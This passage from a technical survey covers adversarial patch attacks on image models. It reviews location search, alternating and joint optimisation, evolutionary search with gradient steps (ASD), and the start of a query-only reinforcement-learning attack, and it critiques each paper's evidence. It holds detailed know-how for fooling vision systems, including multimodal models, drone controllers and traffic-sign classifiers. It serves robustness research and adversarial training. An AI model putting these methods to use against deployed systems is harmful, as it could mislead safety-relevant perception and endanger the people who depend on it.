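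These averages do not show the worst location, because a success rate of 33% could come from a patch that does moderate harm everywhere or from one that does severe harm in some places and none in others.

### Searching for a location with a ready-made patch

An attack that chooses the location first needs a quick way to compare locations. In August 2025, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* introduced PatchMap, a dataset that shows how much a good location helps when the colours stay the same. It covers ten published patches, each optimised for a different target class, pasted onto ImageNet photographs at every second pixel in three sizes. An attack succeeds if it changes a correct label to any wrong one.

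The paper also tests a placement rule that needs no access to the target classifier. A separate segmentation network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to an object. The rule slides the patch's outline over this probability map and chooses the location with the highest total. The table gives success rates for a patch called "Plate" against the classifier ResNet-50.

| Location | 50 × 50 pixels | 25 × 25 pixels |
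|---|---|---|
| Best of four preset positions | 32% | 15% |
| Random | 39% | 19% |
| Guided by segmentation | 46% | 21% |
| Best location for each image | 84% | 79% |

Using segmentation recovered only 7 of the 45 points between random placement and the best location for the larger patch, and 2 of 60 for the smaller one. Most of the worst locations for the classifier lay on the object, but much of the object was not among them, so knowing where the object is narrows the search only a little. Adversarially training the classifier reduced the benefit of segmentation to 3 points for the larger patch.

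PatchMap does not test a plain patch as a control. A plain patch could also cover something important at one of the thousands of locations tried, so it is unclear how much of the 84% depends on the patch's colours.

The paper also has two numerical problems. It gives the area of a 10 × 10 patch as 2% of the image, but on a 224 × 224 image it is 0.2%. The paper also reports about 110 million forward passes, while its stated design of 50,000 images, ten patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions requires about 19 billion placements. It attributes the difference to batching and to dropping patches that would extend beyond the frame. But dropping those patches would remove only about a fifth of the placements, and batching does not change the number of predictions. If each forward pass is one prediction, 110 million would cover every remaining location for about 11,000 of the 1.5 million combinations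 of image, patch and size. The 84% may therefore be based on far fewer than 50,000 images.

*IAP* also chooses the location first, but its score balances how vulnerable a region is against how well it hides the patch. The score favours areas where brightness or colour varies a lot, so the chosen location is not an estimate of where the model is most vulnerable.

### A grey probe and a ten-step trial

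Two 2026 attacks on models that process infrared images compare locations more directly, by testing a trial patch on the model itself.

*InfraQR* limits its grey-patch search to the image border, to test whether a patch away from the main object can still cause errors. It tries five locations on each edge, which takes only 20 forward passes, and 16 of the locations are distinct because neighbouring edges share corners. It keeps the location where the image least matches the description of its true class, then optimises the patch there for up to 1,000 steps.

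*InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) briefly optimises the patch at several locations before choosing one. The attack is meant to make a model report a giraffe that is not in the image. It draws five random locations and takes ten gradient steps at each, using the full attack objective. If one of these trials succeeds, the search ends. Otherwise, the attack continues for up to 290 steps from the location with the best score.

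Both scores approximate the best-content loss. If the trial patch is one that the attacker could use, its loss at ℓ can't exceed φ(ℓ), so

s(ℓ) = φ(ℓ) − g(ℓ), with g(ℓ) ≥ 0

where s(ℓ) is the score and g(ℓ) is what complete optimisation would add. The score ranks locations correctly if g is about the same everywhere. Suppose one location scores 2 now and would reach 3, while another scores 1 and would reach 5. The attack then picks the location that reaches 3, because the other has more room for improvement that the score leaves out.

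The patch in *InfraQR* starts close to uniform grey, apart from three fixed corner marks, so the paper's probe roughly measures the loss before any optimisation. Hu and colleagues measure the loss after ten optimisation steps, which should make g smaller and the ranking more reliable but requires 50 forward and 50 backward passes for five locations.

Hu and colleagues would learn very little from testing locations without optimising the patch. Their patch starts as a greyscale copy of the pixels it covers, which hardly changes an infrared-style image, so all locations would score almost the same. A plain grey probe would help to find places where a patch can suppress the true label, but not places where one could produce their target label, giraffe. Unoptimised grey patches never produced that label in their tests.

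The trial search raised the success rate from 88.48% to 95.15% on CLIP, which matches images with text, and from 75.67% to 86.00% on BLIP-2, which writes captions. The baseline used one random location and up to 300 steps, and it already succeeded 99.88% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. The trial search could take 340 steps and had five chances to succeed early, so the ranking of locations may explain only part of the gains. A better control would run the same trials and then continue from a randomly chosen one.

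*InfraQR* offers less evidence about its probe. Its attack reduced CLIP's accuracy from 98.67% to 0.70%, far lower than competing attacks did, but those attacks used the same locations, so the difference comes from the patches. The experiments do not show whether a random border location would have worked as well.

### One colour step, then one move

Alternating attacks revisit the patch's location as they optimise its colours. The main example is by Rao and colleagues (2020), for use in adversarial training. The closest earlier work they name is *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* by Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), who found that training on small pixel changes gave limited protection against three well-known physical attacks. They instead trained classifiers on images containing a small adversarial rectangle. Rao and colleagues say their own method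 differs in optimising the patch's colours and location jointly.

Their attack starts with random colours at a random location. Each iteration then does the following:

1. It pastes the patch into the image and computes the loss l with a forward pass.
2. It runs a backward pass and takes one PGD step on the patch's colours, keeping each value between 0 and 1.
3. It shifts the patch, with its new colours, two pixels up, down, left and right in turn, and computes the loss for each shift.
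4. If the highest of these four losses exceeds l, it moves the patch there. Otherwise the patch stays.

The attack returns the colours and location from the iteration with the highest loss. Each iteration of this full search needs five forward passes. A lighter version tries one random direction per iteration and needs only two passes.

The patch must not overlap the central 10 × 10 pixels, because it could hide the object there. This leaves 336 of the 625 possible positions, in a ring around the centre.

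Two details in the published pseudocode could weaken the search, although the code itself may handle them differently. The pseudocode computes the loss l with the old colours but the four trial losses with the new ones. Suppose l is 1.0, the colour step would raise it to 1.5 at the current location, and the best shift gives 1.2. The patch moves because 1.2 exceeds 1.0, even though staying would have given 1.5. One more forward pass per iteration would fix this. The pseudocode also checks for overlap with the centre only after it has picked the best direction. If that direction is forbidden, the patch stays put, even when an allowed direction would have raised the loss.

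### What the moves add to the attack

The benefit of moving the patch depends on how many times the attacker restarts. Rao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier they trained on patches at random locations. The full location search raised robust test error from 16.8% to 25.7% with three runs of 50 iterations, but only from 60.9% to 63.3% with their complete set of 33 longer runs.

Random restarts probably explain the difference. Each run starts at a new location and optimises the colours there, so a series of runs is a search over the best-content loss. If a tenth of the locations work for an image, the probability that every random choice misses them is 73% with three choices and 3% with 33.

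The location search also used more computation. Its three runs of 50 iterations took 750 forward passes per image. Without location search, three runs totalling 300 forward passes gave an error of 18.1%, and three totalling 1,500 gave 37.9%. Linear interpolation between these results at 750 passes gives about the same error as the location search's 25.7%. On this classifier, using the same number of forward passes for more colour steps might have worked just as well.

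Maps of where the patches ended up suggest that the search often stops at poor locations. Rao and colleagues ran 1,000 short attacks against each classifier, all on the same image. A patch could fool the ordinary classifier from almost any location, while classifiers trained on adversarial patches were vulnerable at only a few. Many runs still ended at locations where the patch did not change the label. Against the classifier trained with the full location search, none of the 1,000 runs succeeded.

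### Training with location search

Rao and colleagues trained one classifier with each version of the attack. Each training batch was half clean images and half patched ones. The next table gives the trained classifiers' robust test error against the strongest version, the full location search with 33 runs. In one comparison, every training attack had 25 iterations. In the other, each had 50 forward passes, enough for 50 iterations without location search, 25 with one direction and 10 with all four.

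| Location during training | CIFAR-10, 25 iterations | CIFAR-10, 50 passes | GTSRB, 25 iterations | GTSRB, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 85.1% | 76.9% | 93.9% | 91.6% |
| Random | 63.3% | 35.7% | 16.4% | 20.0% |
| Search in one direction | 62.8% | 62.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Search in four directions | 45.1% | 56.5% | 10.6% | 23.2% |

With 25 iterations each, the full search gave the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier, with 45.1% error compared with 63.3% for random placement. With equal forward passes, random placement did better, with 35.7% error compared with 56.5% for the full search. Random placement with only 50 forward passes also beat the full search with 125. On GTSRB, the search in one random direction remained better than random placement, with 10.4% error compared with 20.0%.

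What makes an attack strong probably differs between the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, doubling the colour steps at random locations nearly halved the error, so a search that uses four fifths of its forward passes for trial moves gives up useful colour steps. On traffic signs, the extra colour steps did not help, and location mattered more. Training on patches with random, unoptimised colours at random locations left 79.9% error, which was still better than training on adversarial patches in one fixed spot.

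The comparison gave each method 50 forward passes, but random placement also used 50 backward passes, against 25 for one direction and 10 for four. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward one, the totals are 100, 75 and 60, so the comparison favours random placement by giving it more computation. Each figure comes from a single trained classifier, so some of the differences could be chance. Rao and colleagues call their search greedy and expect more efficient searches to do better. Venkatesh and colleagues later compared the greedy search with an evolutionary one.

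Patch training did not make the classifiers noticeably worse on clean images. On CIFAR-10, test error was 9.7% for the ordinary classifier and 8.8% for the one trained with the full search. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so unlike clean ones that learning to handle them does not interfere with classifying clean images. The training also helped against patches made to work on many images. For one target class, such a patch caused 74.8% error on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and 9.1% on the one trained with the full search.

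### Joint gradients against separate searches

If the patch is pasted with interpolation, the loss has a derivative with respect to the patch's location, so an attack can update colours and location in the same gradient step. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) compared this joint update with separate searches. The target was a small network that estimates a person's position from a drone's camera image. The patch is meant to make the network output one of two chosen positions, whatever the image shows, and has a different location and size for each chosen position. The loss is the distance between the network's output and the chosen position, so a lower loss means a stronger attack.

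The comparison covered three methods:

- Joint optimisation updates the colours, locations and sizes together.
- Split optimisation first updates the colours. For each chosen position it then tries 20 placements, namely the current one and 19 random ones, takes a gradient step on each and keeps the best.
- Hybrid optimisation makes a joint update and then runs the same search over 20 placements.

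On test images, the hybrid method's loss was 42% lower than the joint method's and 4% lower than the split method's, but split and hybrid optimisation took about 30 times as long as joint optimisation. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) extended the methods to several patches and used more images. In that study, the hybrid method's loss was only 14% lower than the joint method's and 0.5% lower than the split method's, and the hybrid method took about ten times as long as the joint method.

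The ranking was also unstable. In the second study, Hanfeld and colleagues attacked a version of the network that stores its weights with lower precision. The joint method had the lowest loss, 0.046, followed by split with 0.048 and hybrid with 0.051. These differences are smaller than the reported standard deviations, which range from 0.012 to 0.024. In the first study, the best method depended on the starting patch. Hybrid was best for random noise, joint for plain white, and either split or hybrid for images of faces. The starting patch also had a large effect on the loss, with the best result ranging from 0.024 for one face to 0.099 for white.

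Both studies favour joint optimisation when computing time matters. Neither reports results for joint optimisation with 10 or 30 restarts, which would take about as long as the hybrid method. The hybrid method's lower loss may therefore come from trying more starting points rather than from separating the searches.

### Soft-edged rectangles

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, alternate for a different reason. They attack object detectors by searching for small patches that blend into the image, to evade a second classifier that screens for patches. They build the mask from ten rectangles with adjustable positions, sizes and weights. The mask falls gradually from full strength to zero along a cosine curve, which makes it differentiable with respect to the rectangles' positions and sizes.

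For a rectangle of nominal width s, the mask is at full strength up to s/4 from the centre, at half strength at s/2 and at zero from 3s/4 outwards, so each edge of a 20-pixel rectangle spreads over ten pixels. The derivative reaches further than with bilinear interpolation, but still covers only the area around the rectangle. The final patch keeps its soft edges, so the attack loses nothing to rounding.

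The search runs for up to 2,000 rounds, each taking one gradient step on the positions and sizes, one on the weights and one on the texture. Zhu and colleagues separate these steps because the best texture depends on the mask and vice versa, and they argue that updating both at once can make the search unstable.

With small steps, though, alternating and joint updates are nearly the same method. For a step size η, a joint update computes the texture gradient at the old mask, while an alternating update computes it at a mask that has moved by an amount proportional to η. The resulting textures differ only by an amount proportional to η². Alternation can therefore stabilise a search with large steps, but it does not help the search leave a local optimum. Zhu and colleagues compare only against attacks with fixed patch positions, so their comparisons do not test alternation against joint updates.

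Zhu and colleagues also show that the choice of loss can disturb the location search. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one object. If the attack targets only the highest-scoring box, the target keeps changing and the patch position becomes unstable. Zhu and colleagues instead attack all boxes that count as detections of the object and give more weight to those that overlap it closely.

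### When alternation stops short

Suppose an alternating attack has fully optimised the colours c at its current location ℓ, so that L(c, ℓ) = φ(ℓ). It moves to another location ℓ′ only if the same colours do better there. In that case

φ(ℓ′) ≥ L(c, ℓ′) > L(c, ℓ) = φ(ℓ)

so every move it accepts leads to a location with a higher best-content loss. Its mistakes are the moves it rejects, such as the one to pixel 6 in the seven-pixel row, which would have required a new colour as well.

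Such mistakes cannot happen if the same patch colours are best at every location, because the attack could find them anywhere and keep them for the rest of the search. The risk grows as the best colours vary more between locations.

Rao and colleagues take only one colour step between moves, so L(c, ℓ) is usually below φ(ℓ) and the guarantee no longer holds. An early move may lead to a location with a lower φ because the colours are still almost random, but the patch can also leave a location more easily when its colours do not yet fit that location closely. Later, the colours fit better and the losses become more informative, but the patch is less likely to move.

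The drone experiments are consistent with this. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld et al.) reports that random placements improved on the current one only during the first few iterations. The search may have found good placements early, or it may have rejected placements that would have been better after more colour steps, because it tested each random placement with a patch already tuned to the current one. Tuning a separate patch for a few steps at each random placement would reveal any that were wrongly rejected.

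Small moves can also leave the search stuck at a local maximum, a separate problem that larger jumps or an exhaustive location step would reduce. Tuning the colours before each comparison, as Hu and colleagues do, addresses the other problem but requires much more computation in an alternating search. Ten colour steps in each of four directions would take 40 forward and 40 backward passes per move, compared with the four forward passes that Rao and colleagues use. Restarting with new colours at a new location can overcome both problems, but the patch must then be optimised from scratch.

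## Evolutionary search refined by gradient steps

A random restart can move an attack out of a poor location, but it discards the losses measured in earlier runs. An evolutionary search keeps that information in a probability distribution over the parameters and draws each new batch of samples from it. Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter improved each sample with a few gradient steps before using it to update the distribution.

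### How CMA-ES adapts its samples

CMA-ES stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes it as a search over continuous parameters that needs only the value of the function at each sample. It keeps a mean m, a step size σ for the overall spread, and a covariance matrix C for the shape of the distribution. The matrix records how widely each parameter varies and which parameters vary together. For an attack that maximises the loss, one generation works as follows:

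1. CMA-ES draws λ samples z = m + σy, where y comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C.
2. It ranks the samples by loss and keeps roughly the better half.
3. It moves the mean to a weighted average of those samples, with the largest weight on the best one.
4. It updates the shape to (1 − a)·C + a·Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ, where the sum runs over the kept samples, wᵢ are the same weights and a is a small learning rate.
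5. It adjusts σ.

The matrix yyᵀ contains the product of every pair of components of y. If the best samples tend to combine a camera further left with a lamp further up, the entry for that pair changes, and the next generation contains more such combinations.

The vectors y are measured from the old mean, which keeps the search from narrowing too early. Suppose the old mean is 0 and the two best samples lie at 1 and 2. Their average squared distance from the old mean is 2.5, so the distribution stretches in the direction of progress. Their average squared distance from their own mean of 1.5 is only 0.25, so using that mean instead would shrink the distribution while the search was still far from the optimum.

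To set σ, CMA-ES keeps a running sum of the mean's recent moves. If the moves point the same way, the sum is long and σ grows. If they cancel out, σ shrinks. The full algorithm also uses a similar sum to update C.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the samples, so a jump in the loss does not disrupt it the way it would disrupt a gradient. However, it scales poorly with the number of parameters, n, because it has to estimate a covariance matrix. This matrix has 28 separate entries for 7 parameters, 153 for 17, and 18,915 for the 194 parameters of an 8 × 8 colour patch and its location. On a simple bowl-shaped function, Hansen finds that estimating the matrix reliably from one generation takes about 10n equally weighted selected samples.

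CMA-ES gets by with far fewer because it accumulates information over many generations. The default population is

λ = 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋

where the brackets round down. This gives 9 samples for 7 parameters and 12 for 17, and Hansen advises against using fewer. The price is slow adaptation. With nine samples per generation, his rule of thumb implies that the shape takes about 17 generations to adapt to 7 parameters and about 100 to adapt to 17.

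### Sample, improve, score, update, keep

Venkatesh and colleagues wrote their framework so that it covers several attacks. It repeats five steps:

1. Sample a set of candidates from a distribution over the allowed changes.
2. Improve each candidate by gradient steps on those parameters that have a gradient.
3. Score each improved candidate by its loss.
4. Update the distribution, giving high-scoring candidates more influence.
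5. Keep the best candidate found so far.

The framework becomes plain CMA-ES if it skips the second step and uses CMA-ES for the fourth. It becomes PGD from random starts if it uses a fixed uniform distribution and a single round, or plain random search if it also skips the gradient steps.

Their own attack, alternating evolutionary sampling and descent (ASD), combines CMA-ES with PGD. Let z be the change to the parameters, m and C the mean and covariance of the current distribution, and L(z) the loss after the change. ASD starts with the identity matrix for C and draws

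zᵢ ~ N(m, C)

It then takes a fixed number of PGD steps from each sample, here without the sign function:

zᵢ ← Π( zᵢ + α∇L(zᵢ) )

Here α is again the step size and Π the return to the allowed range. The k samples with the highest loss receive weights wᵢ = L(zᵢ), and the others receive zero. Dividing by the total gives weights ŵᵢ that add up to 1. The new distribution has

C_new = Σ ŵᵢ (zᵢ − m)(zᵢ − m)ᵀ

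m_new = m + β Σ ŵᵢ (zᵢ − m)

where β is a learning rate. (The published formula for the mean has wᵢ in place of ŵᵢ, but the accompanying text normalises the weights.)

These equations differ from standard CMA-ES in two ways. The weights depend on the size of the loss instead of its rank, so one sample with an extreme loss can dominate the update. The covariance also comes from the latest generation alone. Seven samples span at most seven directions, so with 17 parameters the next random draws would miss at least ten, which only the gradient steps could explore. Venkatesh and colleagues call the equations a simplified version of full CMA-ES, so their code may avoid this problem by keeping part of the old covariance matrix.

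### Returning improved samples to CMA-ES

CMA-ES assumes that its samples come from its own distribution, and gradient steps break that assumption. Hansen (2011), in *Injecting External Solutions Into CMA-ES*, warns that using outside candidates, including ones improved by local search, can often make the algorithm fail. The danger is that a sample much further from the mean than the distribution would normally produce will widen the distribution too much.

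The remedy is to shorten such steps before they enter the update. Hansen measures a step's length relative to the current spread in each direction and limits it to

√n + 2n/(n + 2)

which is 4.2 for 7 parameters and 5.9 for 17. A typical step has a length of about √n, so the limit leaves most ordinary samples alone.

With this safeguard, good outside candidates can greatly speed up the search. When Hansen added one nearly optimal candidate per generation on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long curved valley, the search took about 600 evaluations instead of 5,000 with 10 parameters, and 2,000 instead of 70,000 with 40. A few gradient steps on a classifier's loss will rarely produce a candidate that good. ASD also replaces every sample in a generation, rather than only one as in these experiments.

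The published ASD equations do not limit step length. Π keeps the parameters within their range, but a step within that range can still be long compared with a distribution that has already narrowed. Π also moves samples, and Hansen's tutorial advises against using moved samples in the update without a limit on step length. ASD runs for only a few generations, so the problem may not have time to build up.

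### The traffic-sign benchmark

Venkatesh and colleagues tested ASD on rendered traffic signs because they found no standard benchmark for robustness to changes in a 3D scene. They took 3D models of 56 signs and rendered 200 images of each, with one sign per scene. They put one scene per sign in the test set. The classifier used the first six layers of VGG16, an image network from 2014, followed by three small layers. It classified 95% of the unaltered test images correctly.

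In the 7-parameter version, the attacker controls the camera's azimuth, elevation, tilt and distance, and the light's azimuth, elevation and distance. The 17-parameter version adds nine parameters for the light's colour and one for the sign's shininess. The attacker may change each parameter by up to 20% of its full range in either direction. For example, the camera's azimuth ranges from −60° to 60° in the dataset, so an attack can turn it by up to 24°.

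Venkatesh and colleagues' table of ranges shows that only 15 of the 17 parameters vary. The brightness of the diffuse light has the same minimum and maximum, and the light's distance stays constant in this version.

The number of function evaluations per scene is

samples × (gradient steps + 1) × generations

where the extra 1 is the final scoring. The table shows the settings and the undefended classifier's robust test accuracy. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

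| Attack | Samples | Gradient steps | Generations | Evaluations | 7 parameters | 17 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 225 | 0 | 1 | 225 | 60% | 38% |
| Random starts + PGD | 45 | 4 | 1 | 225 | 51% | 23% |
| CMA-ES | 9 | 0 | 25 | 225 | 53% | 32% |
| ASD | 7 | 3 | 8 | 224 | 46% | 20% |
| Grid | 16,384 | 0 | 1 | 16,384 | 35% | – |
| Grid + PGD | 2,187 | 6 | 1 | 15,309 | 27% | – |

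The grids have no entries for 17 parameters because their size multiplies with every added parameter. Three values per parameter make 3⁷ = 2,187 points with 7 parameters, but 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, with 17. Even if the grid skips the two constant parameters, 14 million points remain. With six gradient steps per point, a single scene would need 100 million evaluations.

ASD was the strongest attack at about 225 evaluations in both versions. With 7 parameters, two other methods were weaker than ASD. Accuracy was 56% under SPSA, the zeroth-order method mentioned earlier, and 59% under Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. ASD was still far from the worst case, since the large grid with PGD reduced accuracy by a further 19 points.

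PGD from random starts came close to ASD, especially with 17 parameters, where the difference was 3 percentage points. Each of the 56 test scenes is worth 1.8 points, so the gap is about two scenes with 17 parameters and about three with 7. Some of the published figures, such as 51%, are not whole multiples of 1/56, so they may be averages over several runs, but the paper reports no measure of variation.

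It is also unclear how much of ASD's lead comes from updating the distribution. ASD tries 56 samples with three gradient steps each, while the random-start attack tries 45 with four. A cleaner comparison would give the random-start attack 56 samples with three steps each, which takes the same 224 evaluations as ASD.

### Evidence that gradients are locally informative

ASD is based on the idea that a gradient can be useful nearby even if following it from a single starting point leads to a poor maximum. Venkatesh and colleagues call the update directions "locally meaningful" and support this with the grid results. With about the same number of evaluations, the coarser grid with PGD reduced accuracy to 27%, while the finer grid without PGD reduced it to 35%.

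This comparison may not show the value of the gradient itself, because grid points sit at fixed positions and moving them in almost any direction might uncover failures between them. Random search is not restricted to a grid, yet adding PGD to it lowered accuracy by 9 points with 7 parameters and 15 points with 17. PGD from random starts also beat CMA-ES by 9 points with 17 parameters. The gradient therefore seems to provide information that a search using only loss values did not obtain from the same number of evaluations.

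Comparing methods by evaluation count favours the gradient methods because it leaves out backward passes. PGD from random starts needed 180 backward passes per scene and ASD needed 168, while CMA-ES and random search needed none. If a backward pass takes as long as a forward one, CMA-ES could have run about 390 evaluations in the time that ASD took.

With 17 parameters, CMA-ES was also limited to 25 generations, roughly a quarter of what its covariance matrix needs to adapt, and a population of nine, below the default of 12. The result shows that CMA-ES is weak on a small budget, but it is little evidence of how it would perform on a large one.

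The local premise fits with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that ten random transformations beat 200 gradient steps. Their gradient attack took all its steps from one starting point, whereas the attacks here took three or four steps from each of dozens of points. Gradients helped more with 17 parameters, perhaps because most of the added parameters change colours without moving edges and so have reliable gradients.

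### Training on altered scenes

Venkatesh and colleagues then used the attacks for adversarial training, with the same settings as before. They compared the results with those from training on freshly rendered scenes with random parameters, and from TRADES and local linearisation, two methods developed for small pixel changes.

The table gives robust test accuracy. With 7 parameters, the test attack was the grid with PGD. With 17 parameters, both test attacks had 50,000 evaluations per scene.

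| Training | 7 parameters, grid + PGD | 17 parameters, ASD | 17 parameters, random starts + PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 28% | 21% | 25% |
| Local linearisation | 30% | 22% | 26% |
| Random scenes | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Random search | 73% | 31% | 52% |
| CMA-ES | 89% | 38% | 64% |
| Random starts + PGD | 80% | 55% | 73% |
| ASD | 89% | 63% | 73% |

With 7 parameters, TRADES and local linearisation barely improved on the undefended classifier's 27% accuracy. Searching for bad scenes helped far more than adding random ones. Training with CMA-ES and training with ASD gave equally robust classifiers, although ASD was the stronger attack. Training with CMA-ES also gave a more robust classifier than training with PGD from random starts, although CMA-ES was the slightly weaker attack. How much an attack lowers an undefended classifier's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to which attack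 to train with.

With 17 parameters, ASD training leads by 8 points when ASD is the test attack, but ties with training on PGD from random starts when that PGD is the test attack. The 8-point lead amounts to four or five scenes.

ASD is the more demanding test because it gave a lower accuracy than the other attack for every classifier in the table. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so the lower figures of 63% and 55% are the better estimates. However, training on ASD may also make a classifier resistant to the particular scenes that ASD tends to find. A fairer test would run both attacks on each scene and count the scene as a failure if either succeeded, ideally adding a third attack that neither classifier was trained on.

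Training had little effect on unaltered images. Accuracy on them was 93% after training, compared with 95% before.

### Patches on CIFAR-10

For patches, ASD uses CMA-ES only for the location and PGD for the colours. In each generation it draws a set of locations, optimises the colours at one of them, and then tests the finished patch at all the others. With s locations, one generation takes

colour steps + s − 1

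evaluations. Seven locations, ten colour steps and three generations make (10 + 7 − 1) × 3 = 48.

The next table compares the attacks when they use a 4 × 4 patch against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The backward-pass counts are calculated from the published settings.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES on colours and location | 48 | 0 | 52% |
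| Rao and colleagues' location search | 50 | 10 | 38% |
| Random starts + PGD | 50 | 50 | 28% |
| ASD | 48 | 30 | 22% |

ASD did better than random-start PGD with fewer backward passes, so its advantage here is not due to extra computation. Testing a finished patch at another location takes one forward pass, which let ASD try 21 locations while random-start PGD tried five.

Rao and colleagues' search used 40 of its 50 forward passes on trial moves, which left only ten colour steps. CMA-ES ran for only six generations of eight samples, far too few to adapt a distribution over all the colours.

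Venkatesh and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-20, a small network, on batches in which half the images were clean. They used 8 × 8 patches and at most 25 evaluations per image. They tested each classifier on 1,000 images with a stronger version of ASD, which used 100 colour steps, 14 locations and 13 generations, or 1,469 evaluations.

| Training attack | Robust test accuracy under ASD |
|---|---|
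| CMA-ES | 5% |
| Rao and colleagues' location search | 30% |
| PGD | 56% |
| ASD | 60% |

CMA-ES failed almost completely as a training attack. Its default population for 194 parameters is 19, so 25 evaluations cover only slightly more than one generation. Rao and colleagues' search was also limited, because 25 forward passes allow only five full iterations.

ASD led PGD by 4 points, or about 40 images, but ASD was the only attack used for testing. Given the tie on traffic signs, determining whether the lead holds generally would require a test with PGD from random starts.

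### When one location's colours judge the others

The general framework improves every sample before scoring it, but the patch version of ASD optimises colours c for only one location and uses them to score the others. The score at another location ℓ is therefore L(c, ℓ), which may be far below the best-content loss φ(ℓ).

For example, suppose the distribution over the seven-pixel row has its mean at pixel 4, and one generation draws pixels 2, 6 and 7. ASD optimises the colour at pixel 2, the first of these, and gets white.

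| Pixel | 2 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with white from pixel 2 | 1.5 | −4 | 2 |
| Gain with its own best colour | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |

If ASD keeps the two best samples, it chooses pixels 7 and 2 and drops pixel 6, the joint optimum. With the gains as weights and a learning rate of 1, the new mean is

4 + (2 · 3 + 1.5 · (−2)) / 3.5 ≈ 4.9

With the correct gains, ASD would keep pixels 6 and 7, and the mean would be

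4 + (4 · 2 + 2 · 3) / 6 ≈ 6.3

ASD's outcome depends on which location comes first. If it had started with pixel 6, it would have found black and recorded the joint optimum immediately. PGD from random starts optimises the colour separately at each location, so with these three pixels as starts, it would find the gain of 4 in any order.

ASD's good results on the undefended classifier suggest that colours that work at one location often work at others on that classifier. Rao and colleagues' maps showed that classifiers trained on patches have fewer vulnerable locations, so colours taken from another location may mislead the search more often. The strong test version of ASD optimises colours at only 13 locations, and PGD could run from 14 random starts with nearly the same number of forward passes.

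ASD could instead take one colour step at every location, as the general framework prescribes. One step and a final scoring at each of seven locations would take 42 evaluations over three generations, slightly fewer than the 48 ASD used. Each location would have its own colours, but after a single step these would still be far from optimal. A compromise would be to optimise the colours further at only the two or three most promising locations.

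### Related hybrids and later use

Memetic algorithms, which combine a population with local improvement, are an old idea. *Adaptive Hybrid Particle Swarm Optimization with Gradient Descent* (2026) traces the branch based on particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move towards the best positions found so far. An early hybrid applied gradient descent only to the best candidate, and later ones applied it to several. The 2026 method adjusts the strength of the gradient steps according to how spread out the candidates are, whereas ASD takes the same number of steps throughout.

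Other work gives mixed support for adding gradients. *EvoGrad* (2025) made several evolutionary methods differentiable and tested them on standard test functions. Its version of CMA-ES improved on the original, but two other methods gained little and sometimes did worse, particularly where the gradient fitted the shape of the function poorly.

Researchers also disagree on how easily externally generated candidates can be added to CMA-ES. *Robust Optimization of Spring Design under Variable Manufacturing Tolerances* (2026) added such candidates to several evolutionary methods but left CMA-ES unchanged, on the grounds that its update would need a redesign. Hansen's limit on step length suggests that a small change can be enough. *Memetic Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Bilinear Matrix Inequality Problems* (2026) guards against a diverging step size more crudely, by resetting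 the mean, covariance and step size to their starting values.

For whole-pixel locations, a more direct improvement would be a version of CMA-ES that handles discrete variables. *CatCMA with Margin for Single- and Multi-Objective Mixed-Variable Black-Box Optimization* (2025) optimises continuous, integer and categorical variables together. Its margin keeps some probability on other discrete values, so the search does not settle on one too early. In a patch attack, this would prevent a narrow distribution from rounding every sample to the same pixel. ASD's distribution may rarely become that narrow in only three generations, but it could in a longer search.

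Searching for position and content together without gradients is practical when the content is very small. According to the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), One Pixel Attack used differential evolution, which creates new candidates by combining existing ones, to search for both the positions and values of a few pixels. A single colour pixel has only five parameters, far fewer than the thousands of values in a large patch.

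The closest later work on 3D scenes, *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026), uses CMA-ES for the opposite purpose, to find views that a classifier recognises. *MAPS* built a collection of 2,618 object models and searched nine camera, light and background parameters for each object. It cites ASD but used plain CMA-ES because its renderer provides no gradients. For the classifier ViT-B/16, the search succeeded on 99.5% of the objects, with a median of seven generations. It used six samples per generation, although the default formula gives ten for nine parameters.

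Finding one recognisable view is much easier than finding the worst view, so this result does not show how well CMA-ES or ASD would work as an attack on such scenes. Other researchers do not appear to have published a replication of ASD or tests of it on full-size ImageNet classifiers, object detectors or scenes with several objects.

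## Searching when the target model reveals only its outputs

The strongest attacks in the previous section used exact colour gradients, which an attacker with score-only access does not have. There are still far fewer locations to search than colour patterns. A 40 × 40 patch on a 224 × 224 image has 34,225 possible positions, but its colour pattern is a combination of 4,800 values.

Every evaluation is now a query to the target model, and the model's owner may limit queries or charge for them. Estimating the colour gradient of that patch one value at a time would take 4,801 queries per step, about half of the 10,000 that many tests allow. Attackers therefore need a way to search the colours with fewer queries, and the method they choose affects how well they can compare locations.

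### Reinforcement learning with a texture dictionary

In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) replace the colour search with a choice from a dictionary of textures. They generated 30 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by clustering texture statistics from training images. A square patch then needs only five numbers: two for its position in the image, one for the texture, and two for where to crop the texture.

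A small neural network, the agent, chooses these numbers by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error:

1. The agent assigns a probability to each possible value of the next number, given the numbers it has already chosen, and samples one.
2. After the last number, the attack pastes the patch and queries the target model.
3. The reward is ln(1 − y), where y is the model's confidence in the true class.
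4. An update makes sequences with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

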